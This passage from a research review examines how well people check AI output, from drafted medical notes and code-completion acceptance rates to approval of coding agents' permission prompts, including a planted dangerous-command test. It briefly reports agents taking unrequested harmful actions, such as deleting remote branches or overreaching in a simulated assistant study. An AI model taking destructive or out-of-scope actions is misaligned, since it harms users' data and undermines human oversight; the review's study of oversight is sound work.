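That is a catch rate of 83%, but it covers only one error. Even if the six doctors were a random sample, the true rate for that error could be anywhere from about 36% to almost 100%. The example is still useful because the tool made the error by itself, whereas the experimenters in most other studies planted errors or picked questions that the AI had got wrong.

The audit also found six drafts that omitted something. When the same six doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes, so the omissions may not have mattered much. The tool's error rate (p) was 2%, or 14% if omissions count as errors.

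*For the record*, a review of software that turns medical consultations into notes, says that readers of any draft may struggle to notice a serious omission because nothing on the page looks wrong. It also reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. That is encouraging, but many speech recognition errors leave a sentence sounding odd, whereas false sentences written by language models usually still make sense.

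Careful editing also takes time. In a simulation that the same review describes, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that rate, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes.

### Attempts to make people check more

First-person hedges raised the catch rate in the experiment by Kim and colleagues from about 33% to about 48%, by the calculation above. The result is surprising because the researchers attached the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. If people had just rejected more answers indiscriminately, they would have rejected as many additional right answers as wrong ones, and their accuracy would have stayed the same. Their accuracy rose by about nine percentage points, so they must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

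Participants who saw first-person hedges may have gained accuracy by checking more. They reported searching the internet themselves for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones, but they were not significantly more accurate on the hedged answers (75.7%) than on the others (73.6%). Perhaps seeing "I'm not sure" a few times made them more careful with every answer. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, and neither the gain in accuracy nor the fall in agreement was significant.

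The first-person hedges also lowered people's average willingness to use the system from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, so a company that adds such phrases to its product may lose some users.

Other ways of showing uncertainty had less useful effects. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* found that marking uncertainty in individual words or parts of words made people agree with the AI more, without helping them detect errors. When uncertainty was marked in the relations that an answer describes, people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, relying on the AI's own account of its uncertainty in place of some independent checking.

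In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that phrases such as "I'm not sure" motivate people to verify an answer. They ran an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and report positive effects on user experience. People who verified an output by reading the AI agent's explanation reported less trust and reliance than people who checked its information sources, but found the process more seamless. These outcomes don't measure how many errors people caught, and lower reliance is an improvement only if people rely less on outputs that are wrong.

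Displaying sources makes answers easier to check, but many people take the presence of a source as confirmation. Kim and colleagues' participants opened at least one of the AI's links for only about a third of the answers, but said they had used their own reading of the linked sources for about two-thirds. Some may have read only the list of links. One participant wrote that if a link's title gave the same answer as the AI, "then I assumed it was the right answer". *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* cites earlier research in which users tended to trust text with references even when the references were irrelevant or made up. Their trust typically fell once they checked the references and found them inaccurate.

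*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing doctors the reasons for an AI's recommendation does not consistently reduce automation bias, and can increase their trust in incorrect advice. A language model can write a plausible argument for a false conclusion, so an explanation helps only if the reader can spot flaws in it.

A more promising approach is to tell people which outputs are likely to be wrong. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The intervention consisted of a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic-light signal based on the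 average judgment of three language models from different families.

Doctors who received both the general statement and the traffic light scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effects of the two. Its score measures the doctors' reasoning, not how many errors they caught. If the traffic light raised the scores, the doctors may not have checked any more than before, because the other language models had in effect done part of the checking for them. The method would then fail on errors that all the models share.

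Making people wait might also encourage them to check. Yazan and colleagues made participants wait ten seconds before moving on, and 63 people still never opened an ordinary web page. But everyone had the same delay, so the experiment can't show whether it made any difference. A delay also helps only people who use the time to look for errors.

Paying people for accuracy seems to have limited effect at the sums researchers usually offer. The bonus that Yazan and colleagues paid was too small to make a web search worthwhile. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* reports that AI advice had this effect even when people were rewarded for accuracy, but it also suggests that stakes help determine whether people let AI advice replace their own judgment or merely inform it. A larger reward might therefore do more.

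### Distrust of correct answers

In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, participants who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were much more likely to reject its answer. This made them more accurate when the chatbot was wrong but less accurate when it was right, and slightly reduced their accuracy overall. Trust improved accuracy when the chatbot was right and reduced it when the chatbot was wrong, and these two effects roughly cancelled out.

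Yazan and colleagues also treat consulting the web for every question, and always preferring web results to the chatbot's answers, as a form of underreliance. These two habits should be distinguished, because someone can check every answer and still accept all the right ones, losing only time, whereas always preferring web results will sometimes mean replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

Rejecting correct answers matters more as AI systems improve. Suppose a person accepts 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones, roughly like the group that saw AI answers without hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. If half of the answers are wrong, as in that experiment, about 87% of the answers she rejects are wrong. If only 2% are wrong and her judgment is just as good, about 12% of the answers she rejects are wrong and the rest are correct. An intervention that makes people slightly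 more suspicious could therefore look helpful in an experiment but do more harm than good with a reliable tool.

### What laboratory tasks cannot show

The error rates in these experiments are much higher than those of most current tools on everyday questions. The AI was wrong half the time in the experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Yazan and colleagues, and in the traffic-light trial. Researchers use high error rates so that they can study enough errors without needing too many drafts. If 2% of drafts contained an invented fact, they would need about 5,000 drafts to observe 100 chances to catch one.

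Questions that AI systems answer wrongly are also getting harder to find. Yazan and colleagues planned to use questions on which earlier models had failed, taken from a public collection, but found that current models could answer most of them. They kept one and wrote the other five themselves, choosing subjects on which published sources conflict. Conflicting sources also make the answers hard to check, so the experiment may understate how well a web search works for catching ordinary mistakes.

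Frequent errors might make participants more suspicious than they would be in daily life. Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people opened more web pages as they went through the six questions, but six questions give people little time to learn. A session this short also can't show how people behave after months of mostly correct answers.

The researchers' quality controls may have made participants look more careful than people usually are. Yazan and colleagues excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Kim and colleagues excluded 252 of 656 complete responses under rules intended to remove bots and inattentive workers. Such rules are a sensible way to remove people who click through a survey for the money, but they may also exclude people who quickly accept every AI answer without looking, the clearest case of the behavior under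 study.

Participants in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues also had to install a browser extension that showed them which pages it recorded. Most people abandoned the survey when they learned about it, and those who stayed knew that somebody could see whether they checked.

However, the participants had little at stake. A wrong answer lost them a few pence at most, harmed no patient or client, and put nobody's reputation at risk. They also answered questions that somebody else had chosen. About 60% of those in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues never sent the chatbot a message. People who ask about their own work know more about what they need and usually have more to lose, so they might check more, but they might also have less time to do it.

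Hospital records suggest that people are choosier at work about the drafts they use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed how 75 health professionals in New York used AI drafts of replies to patients, and found an overall utilisation of 19.4%. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found low uptake in other pilots, and found that clinicians nearly always needed to edit the drafts before sending them. But the New York system drafted a reply to every message without being asked, including the 80% that received no reply. Clinicians may leave a draft unused because the message needs no answer or because they dislike the draft's style. Low use is therefore weak evidence of how many errors clinicians miss in the drafts they do send.

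## Code completion: what acceptance rates show

Code-completion tools suggest ways to finish what a programmer is typing, and programmers accept or reject these suggestions dozens of times a day. The tools log each decision, which provides data on thousands of people doing their own work rather than test tasks, with no researcher watching. The logs record whether a programmer accepted a suggestion, but not whether she read it.

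### How completion works and how the rate is computed

Suppose a programmer types the first line of a function that averages a list of numbers, and pauses. Her code completion tool sends part of her code to a language model, which returns a likely continuation. The editor displays it in grey after her cursor. She can press Tab to insert it or Escape to dismiss it. If she types something different, the grey text disappears and the tool logs a rejection. She can edit or delete inserted code at any time.

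The usual acceptance rate is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number shown. A company can also count lines instead of suggestions, or count only the accepted suggestions that are still in the file some time later. Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) calculated the first and third measures for GitHub in *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*. They used four weeks of data from early 2022 on 2,047 users of Copilot's free preview who had answered a survey. The table gives the average per person. "Mostly unchanged" means that the edits since acceptance amounted to less than a third of the text.

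| Stage | Suggestions per person | Share of those shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shown | 1,872 | 100% |
| Accepted | 504 | 27% |
| Mostly unchanged after 10 minutes | 382 | 20% |
| Exactly unchanged after 30 seconds | 329 | 18% |
| Exactly unchanged after 10 minutes | 241 | 13% |

So the same people, with the same tool in the same month, had a rate of 27% or 13% depending on how it was defined. The lower figures come closer to measuring checking, since a programmer who finds a mistake will usually change or delete the code. But they are still ambiguous, because code that survives for ten minutes may be correct or nobody may have looked at it, and code that a programmer rewrites may have been a good template.

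A company can also raise its acceptance rate without any change in users' behavior. Ziegler and colleagues warn that if a tool split each suggestion in half and offered the halves one after the other, most acceptances would count twice, while rejections would hardly increase. If 30 acceptances and 70 rejections became 60 and 70, the rate would rise from 30% to 46%.

Companies adopted the acceptance rate because it predicts how productive programmers feel, which has little to do with whether they check the code. Ziegler and colleagues compared several measures from the logs and found that the acceptance rate was the best predictor. The correlation was only 0.24, so it accounted for about 6% of the differences in felt productivity between people. The share of accepted code that was still unchanged after ten minutes had no correlation with felt productivity.

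### Rates in the field

Later acceptance rates for Copilot are close to the early one. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) found in usage data that people accepted 30% of Copilot's suggestions on average, and described this as "representing real productivity gains". A review, *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025), reports a rate of about 30% among developers at the consulting company Accenture, 90% of whom said they had committed code that Copilot suggested.

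*Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account from one company. ZoomInfo, which sells business data, had over 400 developers using Copilot. Over 26 days in November and December 2024, Copilot showed them about 6,500 suggestions a day, totaling about 15,000 lines. They accepted 33% of the suggestions but only 20% of the lines. These figures imply an average of more than two lines per suggestion but fewer than one and a half per acceptance. Developers may have preferred short suggestions, which are quicker to read, or taken only part of the longer ones. The 33% rate can't show which, because ZoomInfo counts a partial acceptance as a full one.

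Rates for other tools vary much more. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 66,000 suggestions that 113 developers at a large technology company received over six months from the company's own tool. The paper doesn't state an overall acceptance rate, but its prediction model's results imply that developers accepted only about 10% of the suggestions in the most recent fifth of the data. The tool may have made worse suggestions than ZoomInfo's, or made them at worse moments, so an acceptance rate about a third of ZoomInfo's doesn't show that these developers check more carefully.

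Timing alone can greatly change the acceptance rate. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) describes a filter added to a completion tool at a university research centre. The filter used signs such as typing speed and pauses to predict whether the developer would accept a suggestion, and the tool didn't request one from the model if acceptance was unlikely. Acceptance rose from 18.4% to 34.2%, while the number of requests to the model fell by about 35%. The filter didn't use the code itself, so it couldn't directly distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones.

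Only nine developers used the tool regularly. The filter also probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If the filter had withheld 35 of every 100 suggestions and developers would have rejected all of them, acceptance would have risen from 18.4% to 28.3%. The rest of the rise must have come from another difference between the two periods, such as the tasks or the developers' familiarity with the tool.

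### What predicts an acceptance

Jiang and colleagues compared the circumstances in which developers accepted and rejected suggestions. Accepted suggestions tended to go to developers who had accepted a larger share in the previous week, and to appear in projects where acceptance had been more common. They also tended to come after a longer gap since the previous suggestion, and in projects with less code before the cursor.

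The researchers used twelve such features, none of which describes the suggestion itself, to build a model that predicts whether a developer will accept a suggestion. The model was right 97.3% of the time, compared with about 90% for always predicting a rejection. It was also right 92.2% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of acceptances and rejections. Without the developer's own past acceptance rate, its accuracy on the original data fell to about 91%, hardly better than always predicting a rejection.

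If a model can predict a person's decision without seeing the code, it is tempting to conclude that the person didn't look at the code either. This doesn't follow. Past acceptance could predict future acceptance for at least three reasons, and only one of them is worrying:

- Habit. Some people press Tab readily, whatever the suggestion contains.
- Skill. Some people write clear comments and function names, which give the model more to work with, so they receive better suggestions.
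- Suitable work. Some people write a lot of repetitive code, which a model can complete correctly, and their next task is usually like the last one.

The project-level results suggest that the work itself affects acceptance rates, though a project's history largely reflects its developers. Jiang and colleagues interpret the pattern as a feedback loop in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool.

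In the same study, developers' past tendency to modify suggestions after accepting them did not differ meaningfully between the suggestions they accepted and those they rejected. This is weak evidence against carelessness. People who accept a lot of suggestions carelessly might repair more of them later, but the logs counted only changes made before the next suggestion was triggered, and someone who never reads the code has no reason to repair it.

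The strongest single predictor of acceptance was the version of the programming editor, which Jiang and colleagues used as a stand-in for the version of the AI model. Developers accepted more suggestions in older versions. According to the company, the model's suggestions became less relevant because the company's newer software libraries no longer matched what the model had learned in training. If so, the acceptance rate fell because the error rate rose and developers noticed at least some of the increase.

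Ziegler and colleagues found another pattern that could come from habit or from the work itself. Copilot's American users accepted 23.5% of suggestions at weekends and 21.2% during weekday working hours. The day mattered very little once the researchers allowed for when each person normally programs, which gives little support to the idea that people are less careful at weekends. People accepted more at their usual times, so those who normally programmed on weekdays accepted less on a Saturday.

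An experiment could separate habit from the other explanations by showing the same suggestions, some with planted bugs, to people with high and low acceptance rates. If habit explains the difference in rates, people with high rates should accept more of both the buggy and the correct suggestions. If their rates are high because they normally receive better suggestions, the difference should mostly disappear.

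### Before and after the key press

Programmers can have the same acceptance rate but check suggestions very differently. Suppose three programmers each see 300 suggestions and accept 100, a rate of 33%. Carla reads all 300 and accepts the ones that are right. Dan keeps typing past 200 and accepts the other 100 after a glance. Eva accepts 100 without reading them, looks at them once they are in her file, and deletes half.

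In the labelled Copilot sessions that Mozannar and colleagues collected, programmers accepted 34% of suggestions overall, close to the rates in the field. Individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%.

Many rejections involved no judgment of the code. Programmers often steer Copilot by writing a comment that describes what they want, and Copilot kept interrupting participants with suggestions while they wrote these comments. They accepted only 10.7% of these 234 suggestions, and the 209 they rejected make up almost a third of all rejections in the study. When participants were writing new code, they accepted only 7% of suggestions and mostly just kept typing. When they were examining a suggestion, they accepted it at least 70% of the time. The 34% average therefore combines a high rate for suggestions that participants considered with a very low rate for suggestions they mostly ignored.

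A sensible check rate would measure the share of accepted code that somebody examined, since ignored suggestions do no harm. The participants' labels come closer to measuring this than any log. Participants labelled 61 moments, roughly one in six of all acceptances, as accepting a suggestion now and thinking about it later. In 53% of those cases they examined the code immediately afterwards. In the rest they went on to something else, and may or may not have come back to the code later.

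Accepting suggestions before examining them also made the logs misleading about time. For these suggestions, the log showed an average of 3.25 seconds between the suggestion and the key press, but the average was 15.21 seconds once the time participants spent examining the code afterwards was included. A manager who saw only the log might conclude that people were approving code after a three-second glance, when some of them were reading it properly a moment later. Even when participants had examined a suggestion before accepting it, they examined it again afterwards 19% of the time.

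Examining suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity, including writing new code (14%). The sessions lasted only about 12 minutes, the researchers had set the tasks, and 11 of the 21 participants had never used Copilot before. People trying a new tool while somebody records their screen are likely to look at its output more closely than they would after a year of using it. The study also didn't count the errors participants missed, so it can't show whether the time was well spent.

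Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting accepted suggestions that remain in the code for some period, such as ten minutes. That would remove Eva's deleted suggestions from the total but would not distinguish Carla from Dan.

### Experienced developers on their own projects

Tools that write more than a line at a time give programmers more to read and more reason to read it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers brought 246 real tasks from large open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and coding agent.

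The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's generations. Twelve of the 16 said they read every line of AI-generated code. The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds and found that developers spent about 9% of their time on AI-assisted tasks reviewing and cleaning up AI output.

These are good signs, but the developers had unusually strong reasons to check. The projects had strict standards, and another developer normally reviewed each change before it went in, so a colleague could have seen a careless mistake. METR also paid participants $150 an hour, so they didn't lose money by spending time reading. By the cost argument, people in this position should check nearly everything, while a salaried programmer with a deadline should check less.

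The developers may also be wrong about having read every line, because they misjudged their own speed. They estimated afterwards that AI had cut the time their tasks took by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Even if they did read every line, that shows only how often they checked the code. The trial planted no errors, so it did not measure how many they would have caught.

Time spent checking explains only part of the slowdown. If tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it, they would still have taken about 8% longer had developers skipped all reviewing and cleanup, assuming nothing else changed.

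METR (2026) got different results for speed with tools from late 2025. It estimated that AI reduced task time by 18% for developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for new recruits. The 95% intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group, and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both results are consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and that the true effect could be much larger because some developers kept the tasks they expected AI to help with most out of the study.

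A gain in speed is hard to interpret as evidence of whether developers check the AI's code. They could have become faster because the code needed fewer corrections or because they no longer read all of it, and either could produce the same task time.

### Insecure code

Security flaws are hard for programmers to catch when they check code, because flawed code usually runs and gives the right answer. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave 47 people several security-related programming tasks and let some of them use an assistant based on Codex, the OpenAI model behind the first version of Copilot. On most of the tasks, people with the assistant wrote less secure code than people without it, and they were more likely to believe their code was secure. Those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts wrote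 code with fewer flaws.

Other experiments with tools of that period found less harm. Sandoval and colleagues (2023), in *Lost at C*, had 58 students write a shopping-list program in C. Students with an AI assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% higher than those without one. In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2024), Asare, Nagappan and Asokan found that among 25 participants, those with Copilot wrote more secure solutions to the harder of two problems, but Copilot made no difference on the easier one.

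These results can all be true, because a comparison between groups depends on how often the model suggests insecure code, how often people notice, and how often they would have written insecure code themselves. An assistant can make a poor programmer's code safer even if she checks nothing. The models in these studies are several generations old, so their error rates are weak evidence about current tools. Of the findings by Perry and colleagues, the one most likely to hold for newer models is that using the assistant made people more confident in code that was less secure. An acceptance rate would not reveal this.

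### When agents write whole changes

An acceptance rate makes some sense when a tool offers many small suggestions and the programmer decides on each. A coding agent instead returns a finished change that may be hundreds of lines long. If the programmer sends it back four times and keeps the fifth version, her acceptance rate could be 20% if counted by version or 100% if counted by task. Neither number measures how much of the final version she read. Some agents also write directly to her files before she sees the code, which leaves no acceptance step to count.

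Companies have already moved a lot of work to agents. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research and company statements, reports that the payments company Stripe merges over 1,300 pull requests from agents every week, and that people wrote none of the code in them. It also cites Google as saying that AI generates 75% of its new code and that engineers approve it. "Approve" is ambiguous in the same way as "accept", and each approval covers much more code. The company studied in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) collected data from Cursor until it retired the tool in February 2026. Its developers had by then been using the agent Claude Code for months.

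Completion is still in use, though. When Microsoft introduced two command-line agents in early 2026, engineers who already used Copilot in their editor were more likely than others to try Copilot's agent, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026). But their odds of continuing to use it were 12% to 15% lower than those of engineers who had never used Copilot in the editor. Some of them may have been content with completion. Completion logs will therefore still cover part of the work, probably the part where each output is short and quick to check.

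Acceptance rates have no obvious replacement. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers haven't agreed on a standard productivity measure for these tools, and use acceptance rates, efficiency and self-reports. Timing developers has also become harder because many now run agents on several tasks at once, as METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) points out. If a programmer has three agents running and takes 20 minutes to approve a change, she may have spent the whole time reading it or only looked at it for the last ten seconds.

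*Vibe Coding* cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI, in which the time pull requests spent in review grew several times faster than individual output. Reviewers could be reading more carefully, or changes could be waiting longer in a queue. The reviewer is also usually a colleague, so the data doesn't show whether the person who gave the agent its task read the code before passing it on.

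## Approving the actions of coding agents

To fix a failing test, a coding agent may read a dozen files, edit two of them, install a package and run the test again. Some of these actions can do damage that never appears in the finished code, such as deleting data or exposing a password. Many agents therefore show a permission prompt before certain actions, often shell commands (lines of text that tell the operating system what to do).

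*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes the user's decision as judging what security-relevant effects the command will have and whether they are within the scope of her request. She wrote the request, so she is well placed to judge its scope, but the effects can be much harder to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of an approval prompt for a command that runs a setup script. The command is two words long and looks routine, but its effects depend on the script's contents, which the prompt doesn't display.

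Approving a coding agent's actions is the clearest case of the person who requested the work also reviewing it. A lawyer can use a chatbot's answer without anyone asking whether she checked it, but a developer who gets a permission prompt is explicitly asked to review one action, and the agent waits for her decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes such requests as blurring the line between user and overseer. The two roles conflict because she handed over the task to save time, and every careful review delays it.

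How often users must approve a coding agent's actions depends on the tool. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the default settings at the time required approval for every file edit and shell command. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the coding agent Codex works freely within set limits and needs approval for actions outside them. The user can approve such an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. Approval rates from the two tools would not be comparable, because Codex users see fewer prompts about routine actions.

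### Claude Code's usage figures

The 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported in August 2026 counts only the prompts that users saw. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow-rule, which lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Almost all of them had a very broad rule. Among all active users, 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly equivalent in practice. The share of users with an allow-rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

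Users also started 25% of interactive sessions in a mode with no permission prompts, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Users can't refuse a prompt they never see, so the share of all the agent's actions that they check must be lower than the share of prompts they check.

Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the approval rate as 93%. If Anthropic counted the same way both times, refusals fell from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing. Wider use of allow-rules probably doesn't explain the fall, because these rules mostly remove routine prompts, leaving riskier ones that users are presumably more likely to refuse.

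OpenAI has published less but describes similar habits. In its internal traffic, it found that a "sizable minority" of users had a broad allow-rule of the same kind. It also says that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they lack expertise, are tired of reviewing, or both.

### Plans and commands

Claude Code can also present a written plan for the user to approve. Users reject 39% of these plans, about 13 times their rejection rate for permission prompts.

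A plan is easier for a developer to judge than a command because it describes in ordinary language what the agent would do, and she can compare that with what she wanted. The stakes are also more obvious, since a bad plan could waste an afternoon of her time, whereas she has probably approved hundreds of commands without trouble. She also sees far fewer plans than commands.

The 39% still doesn't measure how often users catch faulty plans, because a developer may reject a sound plan when she prefers another approach. Anthropic doesn't report how many of the rejected plans were faulty, or how many faulty plans users approved. Plans probably also need changing much more often than commands need stopping. And the figures cover users as a whole, so the people who ask for plans may just be more careful than the rest.

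Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Of these, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The developers seem to pay more attention to whether an agent is doing the right task than to its side effects. When Wu and colleagues asked them why they had intervened while an agent was working, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These answers don't prove that developers overlook destructive commands, because agents may propose them less often than they misunderstand tasks.

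In the survey, developers who inspected diffs (the lines an agent has added and removed) less often approved four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords, without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check before they approve. It may also be that a certain kind of developer tends to do both.

Reading an approval prompt more carefully does not help if the prompt leaves out the information needed to judge the command. *Shall We Approve?* pairs tasks that have the same request and command, but the command calls a harmful tool in one task and a harmless tool in the other. Someone who reads only the request and the command can do no better than guess which is harmful, and a developer who has learned this from experience has little reason to keep reading.

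### One dangerous command

Anthropic also ran a planted-error test with 1,053 testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

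The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times and approved it 910 times, a catch rate of 13.6%, plus or minus about two percentage points.

The test gives much stronger evidence about whether users check than the 97% approval rate, which could come from careful or careless users. Each tester faced one command they should have refused, so approving it was an error.

The test measures only the catch rate, v × d, so it can't show whether testers who missed a dangerous command didn't read it or read it without recognising the danger. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully. If that were also the check rate in Anthropic's test, the testers would have recognised the danger in only about 29% of the commands they read. People may overstate how often they read prompts, they may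 often miss the danger in the prompts they do read, or the testers may have been less careful than the practitioners surveyed. More than one of these could be true.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't be sure how well they could tell the dangerous command from harmless ones. If they refused 3% of harmless prompts, as real users did, they were four or five times as likely to refuse the dangerous command as a harmless one. Their d′, the measure of sensitivity introduced earlier, would then be about 0.8, which means they could tell the difference, but not well.

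### Limits of the test

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission prompts, by default, with an automated check that blocks actions it classifies as risky. A low catch rate for people supports that decision, and Anthropic chose the testers, the task and the commands. It doesn't list the commands or say how much the testers earned. The testers are described as "professional testers" in the text but as "paid developers" in the caption of a chart reproduced on Simon Willison's weblog (2026). The difference matters because people who rarely use shell commands would be less likely to recognise a dangerous one.

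The testers also had little reason to protect the test environment. It was temporary and held none of their own files, so a dangerous command may have done no harm that anyone cared about. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. Some of the 910 approvals may therefore have come from people who noticed the danger and reasonably didn't mind. The same testers might stop more commands on a computer that held their own work.

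Other features of the test should have made the command easier to catch. People tend to take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and this command was clearly dangerous. In real use, an agent's mistake can look like a sensible next step. Anthropic's incident records include an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on a project) from a remote server. A developer who had just asked the agent to tidy up could easily approve such a deletion.

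Most real prompts are harmless, so even users who catch only 13.6% of dangerous commands may approve one only occasionally. At that catch rate, a developer who sees 100 prompts a day would approve a dangerous command about once every 12 working days if one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and about once every 116 working days if one in 10,000 is. Anthropic doesn't report how often real prompts are dangerous.

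An Anthropic study provides some evidence that people approve harmful actions in real work. From May to June 2026, Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A language model judged that 6.3% of the flagged sessions in which users approved actions manually contained a serious harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the level of deleting records from a live database. This percentage can't be applied to ordinary sessions, because the safety systems had selected suspicious ones.

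Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. That advice makes little sense unless people can sometimes do better than the testers did.

### Evidence from outside the company

No independent group appears to have repeated the test with a coding agent's commands. Willison, a programmer who often writes about AI tools, asks for independent confirmation of some of Anthropic's other safety claims, but he readily accepts that people will not approve actions safely if they have to click "OK" every few steps.

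The closest independent experiment tested everyday tasks rather than coding. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group of 34 people, who had to approve or refuse every action, refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the necessary ones.

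That is a far higher catch rate than 13.6%, perhaps partly because the prompts described each action in plain language. They included the amount of money, the recipient or the data involved, so participants could judge the effects without technical knowledge. But overreach was also much more common in the study (seven of 18 actions) than danger is in real coding work, and the whole study took about 11 minutes, so participants had little time to grow tired.

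The catch rate also depends on what counts as an error. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. If the airport call is not counted as an error, the group's catch rate rises to about 68%.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the experiment with 36 programmers mentioned earlier, tested how people review an agent's code rather than its commands. Each programmer completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the supplied checks didn't reveal. The programmers had been told that passing these checks didn't guarantee correct code, but they corrected only 28 of the 71 defects with a recorded outcome. For 34 of the 43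 defects they didn't correct, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

| Test | What the researchers planted | Share stopped or corrected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Yan, 34 people outside software | Seven unrequested actions among 18 | about 60% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues, 36 programmers | Two silent defects in six coding tasks | about 39% |

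The people, errors and stakes differed across the three tests, so the rates don't show that commands are harder to review than code. In the third test, skill and time mattered. Beginners corrected 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but part of the extra time must have gone into making the correction.

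*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of problems that people encountered in practice with agents and their files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31 the prompt lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision (some reports fell into both groups). Like court records, such reports can't be used to calculate a catch rate.

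### Approval fatigue

Anthropic uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Software practitioners described this in interviews with Salerno and colleagues. One had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were all similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster. In the accompanying survey, 33.6% of respondents said they had become less careful over time.

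The testers' catch rate was also lower later in a session. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people. Testers who click through prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so the later group may have contained more careless testers from the start. Fatigue probably explains some of the difference, but the published figures can't show how much.

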